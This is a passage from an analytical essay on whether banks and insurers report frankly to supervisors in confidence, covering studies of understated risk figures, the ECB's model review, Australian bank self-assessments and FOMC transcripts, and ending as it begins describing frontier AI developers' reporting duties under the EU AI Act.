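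Supervisors may cause some of this themselves. In *Keeping the “O” in ORSA* (Shepherd, Shaw and colleagues, 2017), chief risk officers in the Lloyd's insurance market in London complained that the PRA and Lloyd's kept asking for more information, until the report was no longer the insurer's own approach to its risks but "merely our 'Own' data". Their boards wanted a few pages of key messages and lost interest in long documents that repeated what they had already read. The PRA had agreed that good reports aren't too long, but then listed business strategy, capital, stress tests and several other subjects that a report must cover.

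Shepherd and colleagues proposed a short report for the board, with the extra material for the supervisor in appendices. They had also considered two separate reports, but thought the supervisor should then receive both so that it could spot any inconsistency. Risk officers have an interest in less paperwork, but a checklist does encourage firms to write something under every heading, even when they have nothing to say.

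Supervisors also learned nothing new from much of the information because it was too old or too thin. Many German insurers carried out the ORSA late in the year using figures from the previous year's accounts. Insurers must also repeat the assessment when their risks change materially, and report the result even if the suspected change turns out to be unimportant. BaFin had received relatively few of these extra reports. Perhaps little had changed at German insurers in those two or three years, or insurers may have been slow to report bad news between the yearly deadlines.

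All 31 insurers in the Swedish survey said they based their capital needs on their own risks, risk tolerance and strategy. But when Finansinspektionen read insurers' ORSA reports, many seemed to have started from the standard formula. Seven of the 31 had said their needs equalled the formula's result. An insurer could honestly reach that figure after analysing its own risks thoroughly, but the supervisor wanted to see the analysis. So the insurers were giving their supervisor, in private, a better account of their work than the documents supported.

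The ECB made fewer comparisons of this kind. Its reviewers assumed that the banks' documents described their real practices, so the review can't show whether a well-written ICAAP was accurate. But the ECB noted that banks' practices are especially likely to fall short of their documents on data quality. Nearly every on-site inspection of banks' credit risk models had found data problems.

The reviews also contain little evidence that the assessments changed firms' decisions. Most Swedish insurers said they had used the results in planning and gave plausible examples, such as changes to reinsurance or dividends. In Germany, much of what insurers wrote about this consisted of "blanket statements" that they had met the requirements. Only six of the 37 banks gave details on using the ICAAP to price products, and seven on using it to set bonuses. In some banks' stress tests, the estimated risks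 came close to the bank's capital or exceeded it, yet no bank explicitly acted on the result.

Few of these faults prove concealment. Finansinspektionen thought that many insurers might not know their risks well enough and that boards might not be involved enough. Eleven of the 31 insurers had outsourced some or all of the work, and EIOPA found that small insurers had the most trouble with procedures and data. The Swedish board minutes are the strongest evidence of ignorance. A firm hiding something would probably be franker in its minutes than in its reports, but Finansinspektionen often couldn't tell from either how the board had taken part. However, the minutes are better evidence of the board's involvement than of its knowledge of particular risks, and directors who expect a supervisor to read them may choose their words carefully there too.

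The published reviews would probably look much like this even if some firms had been very frank. Supervisors write them to correct faults, and the Isle of Man FSA says its report covers only exceptions. In the EU, professional secrecy also prevents supervisors from publishing an admission that would identify the insurer. If a firm candidly reported a failing model, readers would therefore see at most a remark that some firms provided good detail.

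A fair test would compare what the same firm says about the same risk in private and in public. No public version of an ORSA or ICAAP exists, but EU insurers' yearly public reports cover some of the same subjects. Supervisors hold both the private and public reports, so they could count the figures, named events and admissions in each and publish the totals without identifying anyone. None of these reviews made that comparison.

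## Whether banks understate their risk figures to supervisors

Loss forecasts are a better test of a bank's truthfulness than written descriptions of risk, because a supervisor can compare them with the losses that follow. But banks also publish some of the best-studied figures, and only confidential figures show how banks behave when the supervisor is the only reader.

### How a reported figure sets a bank's capital

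Value at risk is a bank's estimate of the trading loss it should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. Regulators set that share at 1%, so a bank with an accurate estimate should lose more than the estimate on two or three trading days a year. The capital rules come from the Basel Committee, where supervisors from many countries agree on common standards. In its basic form, the rule requires a bank to hold capital against trading losses equal to at least three times its ten-day value at risk, which it may calculate by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

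A bank that reports a lower value at risk immediately needs less capital. To discourage understatement, supervisors count breaches, the days in the past year when the bank lost more than the figure it reported. With up to four breaches, the multiplier used to set its capital requirement stays at 3. With five to nine, the multiplier rises in steps and the bank must show that its model is sound. With ten or more, it reaches 4, and the supervisor can make the bank switch to a harsher standard calculation.

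In an invented example, a bank's true one-day value at risk is $10 million, but it reports $7.5 million. The expected breaches assume that daily results follow a bell curve.

| | Honest report | Understated report |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-day value at risk | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Ten-day value at risk | $31.6 million | $23.7 million |
| Capital with a multiplier of 3 | $95 million | $71 million |
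| Expected breaches in a year | 2 or 3 | About 10 |
| Capital with a multiplier of 4 | Does not apply | $95 million |

The bank saves $24 million of capital until it has enough breaches to raise its multiplier. Even the highest multiplier only brings its capital up to what an honest bank would have held all along, and if markets stay calm, the breaches may never happen. Extra scrutiny and the possibility of losing permission to use the model are stronger deterrents.

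### Breaches at banks with little capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks understate value at risk when capital is hardest for them to raise. They took the reported figures and the number of breaches from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, which gave them 497 quarterly observations between 2002 and 2013. Because a bank might understate risk in public filings to look safe to investors as well as to save capital, the study can't separate reporting aimed at investors from reporting aimed at supervisors.

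An accurate bank should have about 0.63 breaches a quarter. These banks averaged 0.54, which looks honest, but the rate varied widely by period. It was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013, so in calm years the banks overstated their risk, if anything. From 2007 to 2009 it was 1.52.

Begley and colleagues then asked whether a bank had more breaches after its equity fell. They compared each bank with its usual record and allowed for conditions that affected every bank in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was lower by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the average number. Extra risk-taking wouldn't explain the increase, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value at risk and so breach it no more often. They roughly estimated that such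 a bank understated its value at risk by about 20%.

A more innocent explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the financial crisis, so their models failed at about the time they lost capital. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at banks near the penalty threshold. At the start of each quarter, they counted each bank's breaches over the previous three quarters. A bank with three can expect about one more and still avoid the penalties, so it has a reason to report cautiously. A bank with four already expects to be penalised, so it has less to lose from reporting a low figure. They argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change suddenly between three breaches and four.

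Banks with up to three earlier breaches averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, and those with four to eight averaged 2.38. Among banks with two to seven earlier breaches, the gap was almost as large, at 0.50 against 2.48. Low equity also had a stronger effect on banks with four or more earlier breaches than on those with three or fewer, and no similar jump appeared at other cutoffs.

The test is clever, but only 24 of its 445 observations come from banks with four to eight earlier breaches. Breaches also tend to cluster in turbulent markets, so a bank that has just had four may soon have more even if it hasn't changed how it reports. When Begley and colleagues excluded the crisis period and compared each bank with its own record, they could no longer distinguish the effect of low equity from zero. Their evidence is mainly about banks under strain in a crisis, when supervisors most need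 accurate figures.

### Different estimates for the same loan

Large banks may also use their own models to set capital against loans. A bank estimates, among other things, how likely each borrower is to default. These estimates determine its risk-weighted assets, which are its total loans and investments, adjusted for risk. The higher its risk-weighted assets, the more capital the bank needs.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) used confidential risk estimates that American regulators collect from banks on syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. Banks in the same syndicate report separately on the same company at the same time. If one bank estimates a 0.5% chance that the company will default and another estimates 1.5%, at least one of them is wrong.

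The working paper *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014) covers 15 unnamed banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default. The difference between a bank with little capital and one with plenty was as large as one percentage point, while the median estimate was 0.7%. For a typical loan, a difference of that size could change risk-weighted assets by a third.

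Three results count against the explanation that low-capital banks are less cautious and believe the low estimates they report. Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself as its capital changed, which controls for any lasting difference in attitude between banks. The pattern was also stronger for loans that made up more of a bank's portfolio, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

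The third result comes from the interest rates that lead banks charged. A bank that believes its own risk estimates should charge more to borrowers it rates as riskier. Low-capital banks' reported estimates explained less of the variation in their interest rates than high-capital banks' estimates did. The low-capital banks seem to have priced loans using information about borrowers that they left out of their reports to the supervisor.

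This is the most direct evidence against the idea that confidentiality alone makes firms candid, because the banks appear to have understated figures that the public never saw. It doesn't show that they would have been more honest in public. Plosser and Santos also compared the banks' estimates with one another, not with later defaults, so a low estimate could have been the accurate one. *Banking on Disagreement*, a more recent study of confidential Federal Reserve data by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes disagreement between lenders partly to differences in their credit models and partly to incentives or private information. Some disagreement is therefore honest, but differences between models alone wouldn't explain why estimates fall as a bank's capital falls.

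### Choosing a method that gives a lower figure

A bank can produce a low risk figure without entering false data, because the Basel rules leave several modeling choices to the bank. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova studied three of these choices at 17 global banks from 2002 to 2019.

A bank can choose how to simulate losses. Historical simulation applies past market movements to the bank's current holdings, while Monte Carlo simulation generates many random scenarios. The bank can also choose how much history to use beyond the required year, and a longer history is more likely to include a bad period. Finally, it can calculate the ten-day loss directly or scale up the one-day loss.

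| Choice | Option that gave a higher figure | Size of the difference | Banks with little equity |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Simulation | Monte Carlo | 10% | Less likely to use it |
| Past data | More than the required year | 50% | Less likely to use it |
| Ten-day loss | Scaling up the one-day loss | 13% | More likely to use it |

Banks with little equity were on average 30% less likely to choose what Mariathasan and colleagues call conservative methods. The results for simulation and past data are consistent with weak banks trying to save capital, though a weak bank may also prefer a simpler method because it costs less to run. The last row doesn't fit the capital-saving explanation. The paper counts calculating the ten-day loss directly as the conservative choice, but scaling up a shorter-period loss gave the higher figure, so the weaker banks tended to choose the method that made them look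 riskier.

Except in volatile periods, the lower figures did not lead to frequent breaches, so the banks that reported them seldom faced a higher multiplier. The version accepted for publication, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), adds that banks using a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it to the regulator.

The risk figures and the model descriptions both came from public reports, which makes the banks' behavior hard to classify. The banks disclosed their method, the rules allowed it, and supervisors must approve a model before a bank can use it to set capital. A bank that says it uses one year of data is open about its method, but it would be less than candid if it knew the year was unusually calm and didn't say so.

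### What the ECB's inspectors found

The ECB had much more access than the researchers did. In 2016 it began a review of the models that euro-area banks use to set their capital, and between 2017 and 2019 its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Of the investigations, 161 covered loans, 31 trading and eight the risk that a trading partner would default. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings, about 30% of them severe.

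The ECB estimates that the measures it imposed and the model changes it approved during the review raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the risk-weighted assets that the inspected models covered. The banks' main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points on average. In its *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*, the ECB spreads the increase over 2018 to 2021 and says it can't estimate the full effect in advance because that depends on how each bank fixes its model.

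Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) treated the €275 billion as risk that banks had failed to report. In its press release (2021), the ECB said more neutrally that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated". The ECB's wording is better supported. Some shortcomings arose because the rules were unclear or because national supervisors had understood them differently before the ECB took over. Others were departures from rules that were still in draft.

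The total is also weak evidence on whether the errors were deliberate, because the ECB mostly corrected mistakes that led to too little capital. It acted on these at once, often by setting a minimum for the estimate until the bank repaired its model, but had no similar reason to rush when a mistake led to too much capital. Corrections of this kind would have raised the total even if banks had made honest errors in both directions. In some cases inspectors also set a minimum because nobody could reliably measure the error.

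The ECB illustrates one common mistake with an invented bank that is growing quickly.

| Year | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 30 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 40 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 2,100 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2,400 | 55 | 2.3% |

The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. Several banks instead divided all the defaults by all the borrowers, which gives 2.7% here because the later years had more borrowers and lower default rates. An analyst could easily make this mistake in good faith, but a bank could also do it on purpose to hold less capital, and the calculation would look the same.

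One comparison suggests that not every choice favored the bank. Of the 31 banks with trading models, eight defined the 1% cutoff in a way that led to less capital than the ECB's simplified approach, and eight used a more conservative definition. On other points, the banks leaned toward methods that Mariathasan and colleagues associate with lower figures. Nineteen used historical simulation, while seven used Monte Carlo, and 22 used only about a year of data.

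Trading models accounted for only about €11 billion of the increase, according to *ECB’s Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks’ market risk models* in the trade publication Risk.net. This fits the view that banks report more honestly when their figures can be checked, because supervisors can compare a trading model with results every day, whereas a bad loan may take years to default. But banks also hold much less capital against trading than against loans, which would produce the same pattern.

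The prospect of inspection alone seems to have changed how some banks behaved. Some improved their models before the inspectors arrived, and others withdrew requests to use new models once they realized the models wouldn't meet the rules. Banks that aimed only to describe their risks accurately would have had less to change.

In the ECB's evidence, the default estimates and model documents went only to supervisors, but banks publish the capital ratios calculated from the estimates. A low estimate could therefore have pleased investors as well as reducing the capital a bank had to hold.

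### Does the capital charge explain the bias?

Defenders of confidentiality can reply that all these figures affect how much capital a bank must hold. If a bank raises its estimate of a borrower's chance of default, a formula raises its capital requirement, however sympathetic the supervisor is. A narrative report such as an insurer's ORSA doesn't feed into a formula, so its writer may have less reason to understate risks.

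The best support for this reply is a German study by Markus Behn and colleagues, which Plosser and Santos describe. It covered companies with at least two loans from the same bank, where the bank's own model set the capital for one loan and a standard rule set it for the other. Banks reported lower probabilities of default for the loans under their own models, but those loans defaulted more often. Banks don't publish default estimates for individual borrowers, so the audience was presumably the same for both loans and the main difference was the effect on capital. The ICAAP documents that the ECB reviewed in 2019 also support the reply. In them, banks' own estimates of total risk, which affect capital less automatically, were on average higher than the minimum rules implied.

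So firms probably understate risk less in their written reports than banks do in their figures. But few confidential reports are entirely free of consequences, since the ICAAP and the ORSA can both lead to higher capital requirements. Some banks in Plosser and Santos's sample were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements. They knew the estimates eventually would, and a firm writing a narrative report may also anticipate later consequences.

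Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, worked out how a regulator could get truthful figures from banks that know more about their own risk than it does. In her model, a bank reports its chance of failure, holds capital according to the report and pays a penalty if it fails. The penalty has to be larger for a bank that reported a low risk. Without penalties, every bank in the model would report the lowest risk possible.

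In the simplest version, banks care only about average costs. Suppose reporting a low risk saves a bank $1 million, and a risky bank has a 10% chance of failing while a safe one has a 2% chance. If a bank that reported a low risk has to pay an extra $20 million when it fails, a low report costs the risky bank $2 million on average, so it tells the truth. The same report costs the safe bank only $0.4 million, so it still reports a low risk. Any extra penalty between $10 million and $50 million would lead both banks to report truthfully.

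The $1 million gain from understating risk is smaller in a narrative report, perhaps almost nothing. But the penalty may also be close to nothing, because nobody counts the breaches of a sentence like "our controls are effective". Even a small inconvenience from being frank could then make a firm vague. Whether a firm writes more frankly without a capital charge depends on whether the gain or the penalty falls further.

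Even for figures that supervisors do check, Sizova thinks the penalties are too weak. She used public data on 19 banks from 2002 to 2016. After American regulators changed their rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported less risk, and their losses exceeded the reported figures more often. She also notes that the latest Basel rules halve the extra multiplier for such breaches.

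Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's breaches with the average for all banks, which would help a supervisor tell a bad quarter from a dishonest report. Plosser and Santos see a danger in such formal comparisons. A bank that expects its supervisor to question unusual estimates may report what it thinks the borrower's other lenders will report, even if it has learned that the borrower is in trouble.

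## What happened when confidential words became public

Outsiders can rarely read the self-assessments that firms write for their supervisors. Australia is a partial exception, because two of its largest banks published self-assessments that their supervisor had requested in confidence. The US Federal Reserve offers a cleaner comparison, though in a different setting. In 1993 the members of its rate-setting committee learned that the public would be able to read what they said in private meetings, and economists have compared how they spoke before and after.

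### Australia's 36 self-assessments

In May 2018 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, released the report of an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank. The inquiry concluded that years of financial success had made the bank complacent about non-financial risks, such as breaking rules or treating customers badly. APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. It then asked the boards of 36 other institutions to assess in writing whether they had similar problems. It prescribed no format, because it wanted to see how seriously each board took the task. All 36 had replied by mid-December.

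The following May, APRA reported in *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) that most institutions had examined themselves critically. Some had copied the inquiry's methods, using case studies, interviews and staff surveys. A small number took a "tick the box" approach and argued that the inquiry's findings couldn't apply to a business of their size or type.

APRA quoted some of the reports without naming the institutions. One institution wrote that it had no single report covering all the audit, risk, regulatory and customer problems it still had to fix. Another admitted that it had not checked a fairly high proportion of its controls on time. A third described a problem that stayed open for years while responsibility passed from one manager to another, until everyone originally accountable had left. These admissions are more damaging than almost anything in the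 supervisors' published reviews of ORSAs.

The circumstances probably encouraged some of this frankness. APRA had asked directly about weaknesses and had given the boards a finished inquiry to compare themselves with. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, was also exposing misconduct across the industry, so a bank that kept quiet about a problem had good reason to fear it would come out anyway.

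APRA complained that only a few reports contained new insights. By the institutions' own account, their boards already knew about most of the weaknesses. That is a fair criticism of the boards, but it isn't a sign that the reports lacked candor, because a firm being candid tells the supervisor what it already knows. APRA's deputy chair, John Lonsdale, said in its announcement that the reports had given valuable insight into the "depth and totality" of the problems.

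Boards were much gentler on themselves. Many reports described a respected board, strong executives and a good tone from the top, yet admitted weaknesses under most or all of the inquiry's headings. Institutions largely denied being complacent, insular or too collegial, the traits the inquiry had found at Commonwealth Bank. APRA wondered whether boards had a blind spot about their own effectiveness. They may also have been protecting themselves, since each board had to endorse its institution's report. In either case, promising to keep the reports from the public did not prevent this. A risk manager who drafts a report for the board's approval has reason to go easy on the board, whoever reads it afterwards.

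### Who the banks were writing for

National Australia Bank (NAB), Westpac and ANZ, the three largest banks that APRA asked, made different decisions about publication.

| | NAB | Westpac | ANZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text became public | November 2018 | July 2019 | Not by August 2019 |
| Probable intended readers | APRA, customers and shareholders | APRA | APRA |
| Overall judgment | "Significant shortcomings" in managing non-financial risk | Shortcomings, but no doubt about its basic ability | "Many critical findings", according to its chairman |
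| Judgment of the board | Sometimes not demanding enough | Mostly favorable | Three areas need more of its attention, according to its chairman |

ANZ's self-assessment is the clearest case of a report written in confidence. In *Gonski: our self-assessment and what we are doing*, the bank's chairman, David Gonski, explained that APRA had asked for confidentiality so that institutions would be "full and frank". He said the bank was not publishing the report because it was respecting that request and because staff had contributed on the understanding that the report would stay private.

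Westpac also seems to have written mainly for APRA. It sent APRA its report in November 2018 and gave investors only a summary in its 2019 interim results. It released the full text on 11 July 2019, the day it announced that APRA was raising its capital requirement (Westpac (2019)). Banking Day's *Once an open book ANZ suspect and unaccountable* described the bank as reluctant.

NAB, by contrast, published its report within weeks of finishing it, and before APRA's deadline. In the foreword, the chairman, Ken Henry, thanks employees and discusses how to earn back customers' trust. The bank also promises to update customers and shareholders on its progress (NAB (2018)). The final wording was therefore almost certainly meant for the public, although the bank may have decided to publish only after its staff had gathered the evidence.

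Westpac's report was less self-critical than NAB's on the most sensitive subject, the opposite of what we would expect if confidentiality made banks franker. NAB admitted that its board and senior executives were at times not as "inquiring, challenging and demanding as they should have been". It also wrote that they had been too quick to accept convenient explanations for their mistakes, and that the voice of its compliance staff had been too weak. Westpac's review team decided that the bank's shortcomings "do not aggregate to a level of significance" that would cast doubt on its basic ability to manage non-financial risk, as Broker Daily's *Major bank acknowledges GAC ‘shortcomings’ to regulator* (2019) reported. The team also thought the complacency found at Commonwealth Bank was not prominent at Westpac. Hastie (2019), in *ANZ stands alone among the big four*, noted that Westpac's board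 came out well and called NAB's assessment the more damning of the two.

Westpac wrote some things a bank would not normally tell investors. Its reviewers found that concern for strong financial results could crowd out spending on risk and compliance, and that staff could use committees as "safe harbours from personal risk" (Banking Day's *Ad hoc consequences strands Westpac legacy*). Some employees feared the consequences of challenging their superiors.

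The comparison can't show what publication does, because NAB and Westpac are different banks. NAB may have had more to admit. The head of the Royal Commission later singled it out and doubted its willingness to decide for itself what was right. NAB also had fairly little to lose by showing contrition in late 2018, when the public already thought badly of banks, and it could admit to neglecting customers while assuring investors that it managed its financial risks well. Much of its summary is general enough to fit any large bank, but the evidence behind its self-assessment was more specific. The review team read more than 1,000 documents, held more than 50 interviews and examined three incidents in detail, including a flaw, first identified by staff in 2014, in how the bank checked its loan security documents.

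Comparing one bank's public and private statements would be more informative, and two fragments make this possible for Westpac. In a letter to shareholders, its chairman wrote that the bank's arrangements "in their totality generally support" sound management of non-financial risks, according to Banking Day's *Less risk maturity at Westpac*. The confidential report used nearly the same wording. The chairman also told shareholders that accountability was "diluted". Westpac therefore gave APRA and its investors about equally reassuring versions of its main conclusion.

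The other fragment supports the case for confidentiality. In June 2018 NAB's chairman reportedly told partners at the accounting firm EY that he was confident the bank was currently selling products it would later have to put right. The foreword he signed that November contains nothing as direct. The remark comes from a newspaper article cited in an MP's written questions to APRA, which the Parliament of Australia published. EY was conducting the review of the bank's risk management that APRA requires every three years, and the questions also cited press reports that EY had "watered down" its findings. If those reports were right, even a frank private remark might not have reached APRA, because it had to pass through reviewers the bank had hired.

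ANZ's case shows how outsiders judge a firm that doesn't publish its self-assessment. ANZ said it had no objection to publication but that the decision was APRA's, while APRA seemed to be leaving it to the bank. Reporters speculated. In August 2019 ANZ's chairman, Gonski, published a summary (Simpkins 2019, *ANZ chairman spills on self-assessment*). It described a culture in which staff did not always speak up and often ended up doing nothing, but it named no incidents. Graeme Samuel, who had led a government review of APRA, called the summary "rather strange" and told MPs that all the self-assessments should be public (Rogers, *Samuel snaps at defiant banks and APRA*), but only a handful were published. ANZ's was still secret years later, when APRA raised the bank's capital requirement again and Banking Day's *Paul O’Sullivan, release the suppressed 2018 Self-Assessment* called it a document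 "rumoured to make grim reading".

### What the admissions cost

On 11 July 2019 APRA raised the minimum capital of ANZ, NAB and Westpac by A$500 million each. It said the increases reflected "higher operational risk identified in their risk governance self-assessments" and would last until the banks closed the gaps they had reported (APRA (2019)). The European directive, by contrast, bars supervisors from using an ORSA to calculate a capital requirement.

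The direct cost was modest. ANZ put the effect on its main capital ratio at 0.18 percentage points in *APRA to apply additional operational risk capital requirement* (2019), and Westpac put its own at about 0.16 points. Banks also keep the money in an add-on, unlike a fine. If shareholders' capital costs a bank 6 percentage points a year more than borrowing (an invented figure), A$500 million of extra capital costs A$30 million a year. Being named in an announcement probably hurt the banks more.

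A bank deciding how frank to be next time could note that APRA, in its announcement, gave the three banks no credit for reporting the problems themselves. It might also conclude that wording matters little once it has admitted something serious, because NAB's harsher report did not lead to a larger add-on than Westpac's milder one. Each add-on would last until the bank had fixed what it had listed, so a longer list meant more work before the extra capital could be released. NAB had committed to 26 actions and Westpac to 45 recommendations. A bank that had listed five problems would have had less to finish, unless APRA rejected the list.

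Commonwealth Bank, whose weaknesses came out through APRA's own inquiry, had to hold A$1 billion, twice the A$500 million required of the banks that assessed themselves. APRA never offered a lower requirement in return for admitting weaknesses, and Commonwealth Bank's failings may have been worse. But if the difference did reward candour, a bank would do better to admit a weakness whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above one half.

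APRA's treatment of the institutions that treated the exercise as box-ticking would reveal more about the incentives. In May 2019 it promised closer supervision that would depend partly on the quality of each self-assessment, and in July it was still considering add-ons for other institutions. If the evasive institutions received only a critical letter, that would discourage candid ones.

The three banks had already written their reports when the add-ons were imposed, so the add-ons can't have influenced them, except that the banks knew what had happened to Commonwealth Bank. Any effect would appear in a second round. The Australian Treasury's *APRA Capability Review* (2019), which Samuel led, recommended that institutions repeat their self-assessments every two years and that APRA publish each report with its judgment of it and any corrections it ordered. The review panel also found that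 APRA's bias against transparency came partly from a desire to keep an open dialogue with the firms it supervised, which is the usual argument for confidentiality. The panel considered the failure to publish the first round a "missed opportunity", according to MinterEllison's *Capability review finds APRA's culture and regulatory approach need a reset*. APRA (2019) supported the recommendation but promised only to publish a strategy by the end of the year.

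Under the panel's proposal, a bank that admitted a weakness could face both extra capital requirements and a public reaction. According to the theories of speaking to two audiences, this would make a weak bank less frank unless lying to APRA in public was riskier than lying to it in private. Publication might make lying riskier, because employees and customers could contradict what they read.

### Westpac's second report

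Westpac's reassuring conclusion looked wrong by November 2019, when AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crime agency, took the bank to court, alleging among other things that it had failed to report many international money transfers. In December, APRA doubled Westpac's capital add-on to A$1 billion and required the bank to reconsider its plan for fixing the weaknesses it had reported in 2018.

In the reassessment, published in July 2020, Westpac called its risk culture "immature and reactive" in important respects. It named that culture as one of five root causes, along with an overly complex organization, confusion over who was responsible for managing risks, a shortage of skills and poor follow-through (Westpac (2020)). Most of this diagnosis was not new, since its reviewers had already described a liking for complexity and a tendency to lose focus between an idea and its execution in 2018.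 But the 2018 report treated these traits as shortcomings in a basically sound bank, while the 2020 report treated them as causes of continuing failure.

Westpac's leaders pointed out that the 2018 report had warned that immature risk management could lead to further problems. That warning was correct, but the report also concluded that nothing cast doubt on the bank's basic ability, which could easily have reassured a supervisor reading it in 2018. The favorable view of the board proved less accurate. Investor Daily's *Westpac soul searching finds serious shortcomings* reported that the bank concluded in 2020 that its directors and top executives needed to refocus their oversight of non-financial risk.

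The greater frankness in 2020 could have several explanations. Westpac published the second report as soon as it was complete, and an outside consultancy, Promontory, checked the work. By then the bank had little left to hide, since a lawsuit against it had made some of its failings public. It also had a new chairman, who could criticize the 2018 work without criticizing himself. Any of these could have produced a harsher report even if the audience had not changed.

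It's also unclear whether the 2018 report was evasive or mistaken. To find out, an investigator would need to learn what Westpac's compliance staff knew about the unreported transfers when the bank finished the report, and whether anyone told the review team.

Whether or not the 2018 report was candid, it changed too little at Westpac. The bank told investors in May 2020 that it had implemented 30 of the 45 recommendations "from a design standpoint", but two months later it admitted that the change had been only incremental. In December 2020 APRA found that long-standing weaknesses remained after almost two years of work and had contributed to new problems. It also judged the bank's revised plan too limited (APRA (2020)). Westpac signed a legally enforceable promise to draw up a single plan, have outsiders check its progress, and make named executives and directors responsible for the results,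 with consequences for their pay. Although APRA had received the 2018 report, it learned how serious the weaknesses were only after another agency's lawsuit.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Australian banks differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of the audience. The Federal Reserve is a better comparison, because the same committee, under the same chairman, went from expecting its discussions to stay private to expecting them to be published.

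The Federal Reserve's governors and the presidents of its regional banks meet as the Federal Open Market Committee to set American interest rates. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Most members assumed that the tapes were then erased, but staff had kept typed transcripts going back to the 1970s. In October 1993, under pressure from Henry González, who chaired the House banking committee, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after five years. The transcripts therefore cover meetings from both before and after participants began to expect that outsiders would read their exact words.

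Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used this change in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They read what each member said about Greenspan's interest rate proposal and recorded whether the member disagreed. Formal votes would have missed most of the disagreement. Meade's earlier study, *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005), found that members disagreed in about 30% of cases during discussion but in only 7.5% of official votes.

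Meade and Stasavage found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after 1993, which they attribute to members' concern for their reputations. In a private meeting, a member who doubts the chairman's proposal can say so with little risk and may improve the decision. If outsiders will read the exchange and believe the chairman is usually right, objecting may make the member look incompetent, so the member keeps quiet.

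Other things changed at about the same time. In early 1994 the Federal Reserve began announcing its rate decisions straight after meetings, which may have made members more eager to appear united. Greenspan's reputation also grew during the 1990s, and members may have disagreed less because they trusted him more. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 can't separate these influences from the effect of publishing the transcripts.

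Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to deal with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). They reasoned that the prospect of publication should affect newer members more than long-serving ones, because newer members have more to prove. Comparing how the two groups' behavior changed should largely cancel out events that affected everyone, such as a change in the economy.

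The researchers used software that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about, and they counted how often members spoke and cited figures. The meetings had two main parts, a discussion of the economy and then a debate about interest rates, and publication seemed to affect them differently. In the discussion of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures after 1993, relative to experienced members, which suggests that they prepared better. In the debate about interest rates, they joined less in the back-and-forth and kept to fewer topics, which suggests that they became more cautious.

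Hansen and colleagues then asked whether better preparation outweighed the added caution. They measured a member's influence by whether the topics that member raised turned up later in what the others, including Greenspan, said. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so Hansen and colleagues concluded that better preparation probably did outweigh the added caution. But this measure is indirect, because a committee can take up a newcomer's well-prepared points without hearing the objection the newcomer decided not to make. The method also estimates only how much more the newer members changed than the others, so it would not detect an effect of publication that made everyone equally cautious.

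Thomas Hoenig, a participant who later campaigned for banks to publish their examiners' findings, told the committee in 1995 that taping had had a chilling effect on its discussions and that he saw many more people reading prepared statements.

Risk managers draft a corporate self-assessment, committees revise it and the board approves it, so publication can't make the final text much less spontaneous. Publication might still lead firms to prepare more carefully if they treat the report as a formality, as those that ticked boxes for APRA did. But the committee members whose words were published were protecting their own reputations, while a firm that publishes also risks lawsuits and damage to its share price and funding. The members' words also stayed private for five years, whereas NAB's admissions were public within weeks.

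The studies are more relevant to how firms gather the material. NAB's reviewers interviewed directors and executives and ran focus groups, and Westpac's reviewers spoke to about 50 employees in 2020. Those conversations resemble the committee's meetings. A junior manager who disagrees with the chief executive about a risk has the same reason to keep quiet as a new committee member who disagreed with Greenspan, and a stronger one if the chief executive will read the notes. Gonski's concern for the people who contributed to ANZ's report is reasonable, but it mainly justifies protecting the interviews, which a firm can keep private and anonymous while publishing its conclusions.

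## What frontier AI developers report, and to whom

Many frontier AI developers publish a system card when they release a model, describing its abilities, the tests it went through and the safeguards around it. Rules in the European Union and three American states also require, or will soon require, the largest developers to send reports on their models to government, and the public won't see most of those reports.

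### The rules

In Europe the AI Act is binding, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply with it. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models.

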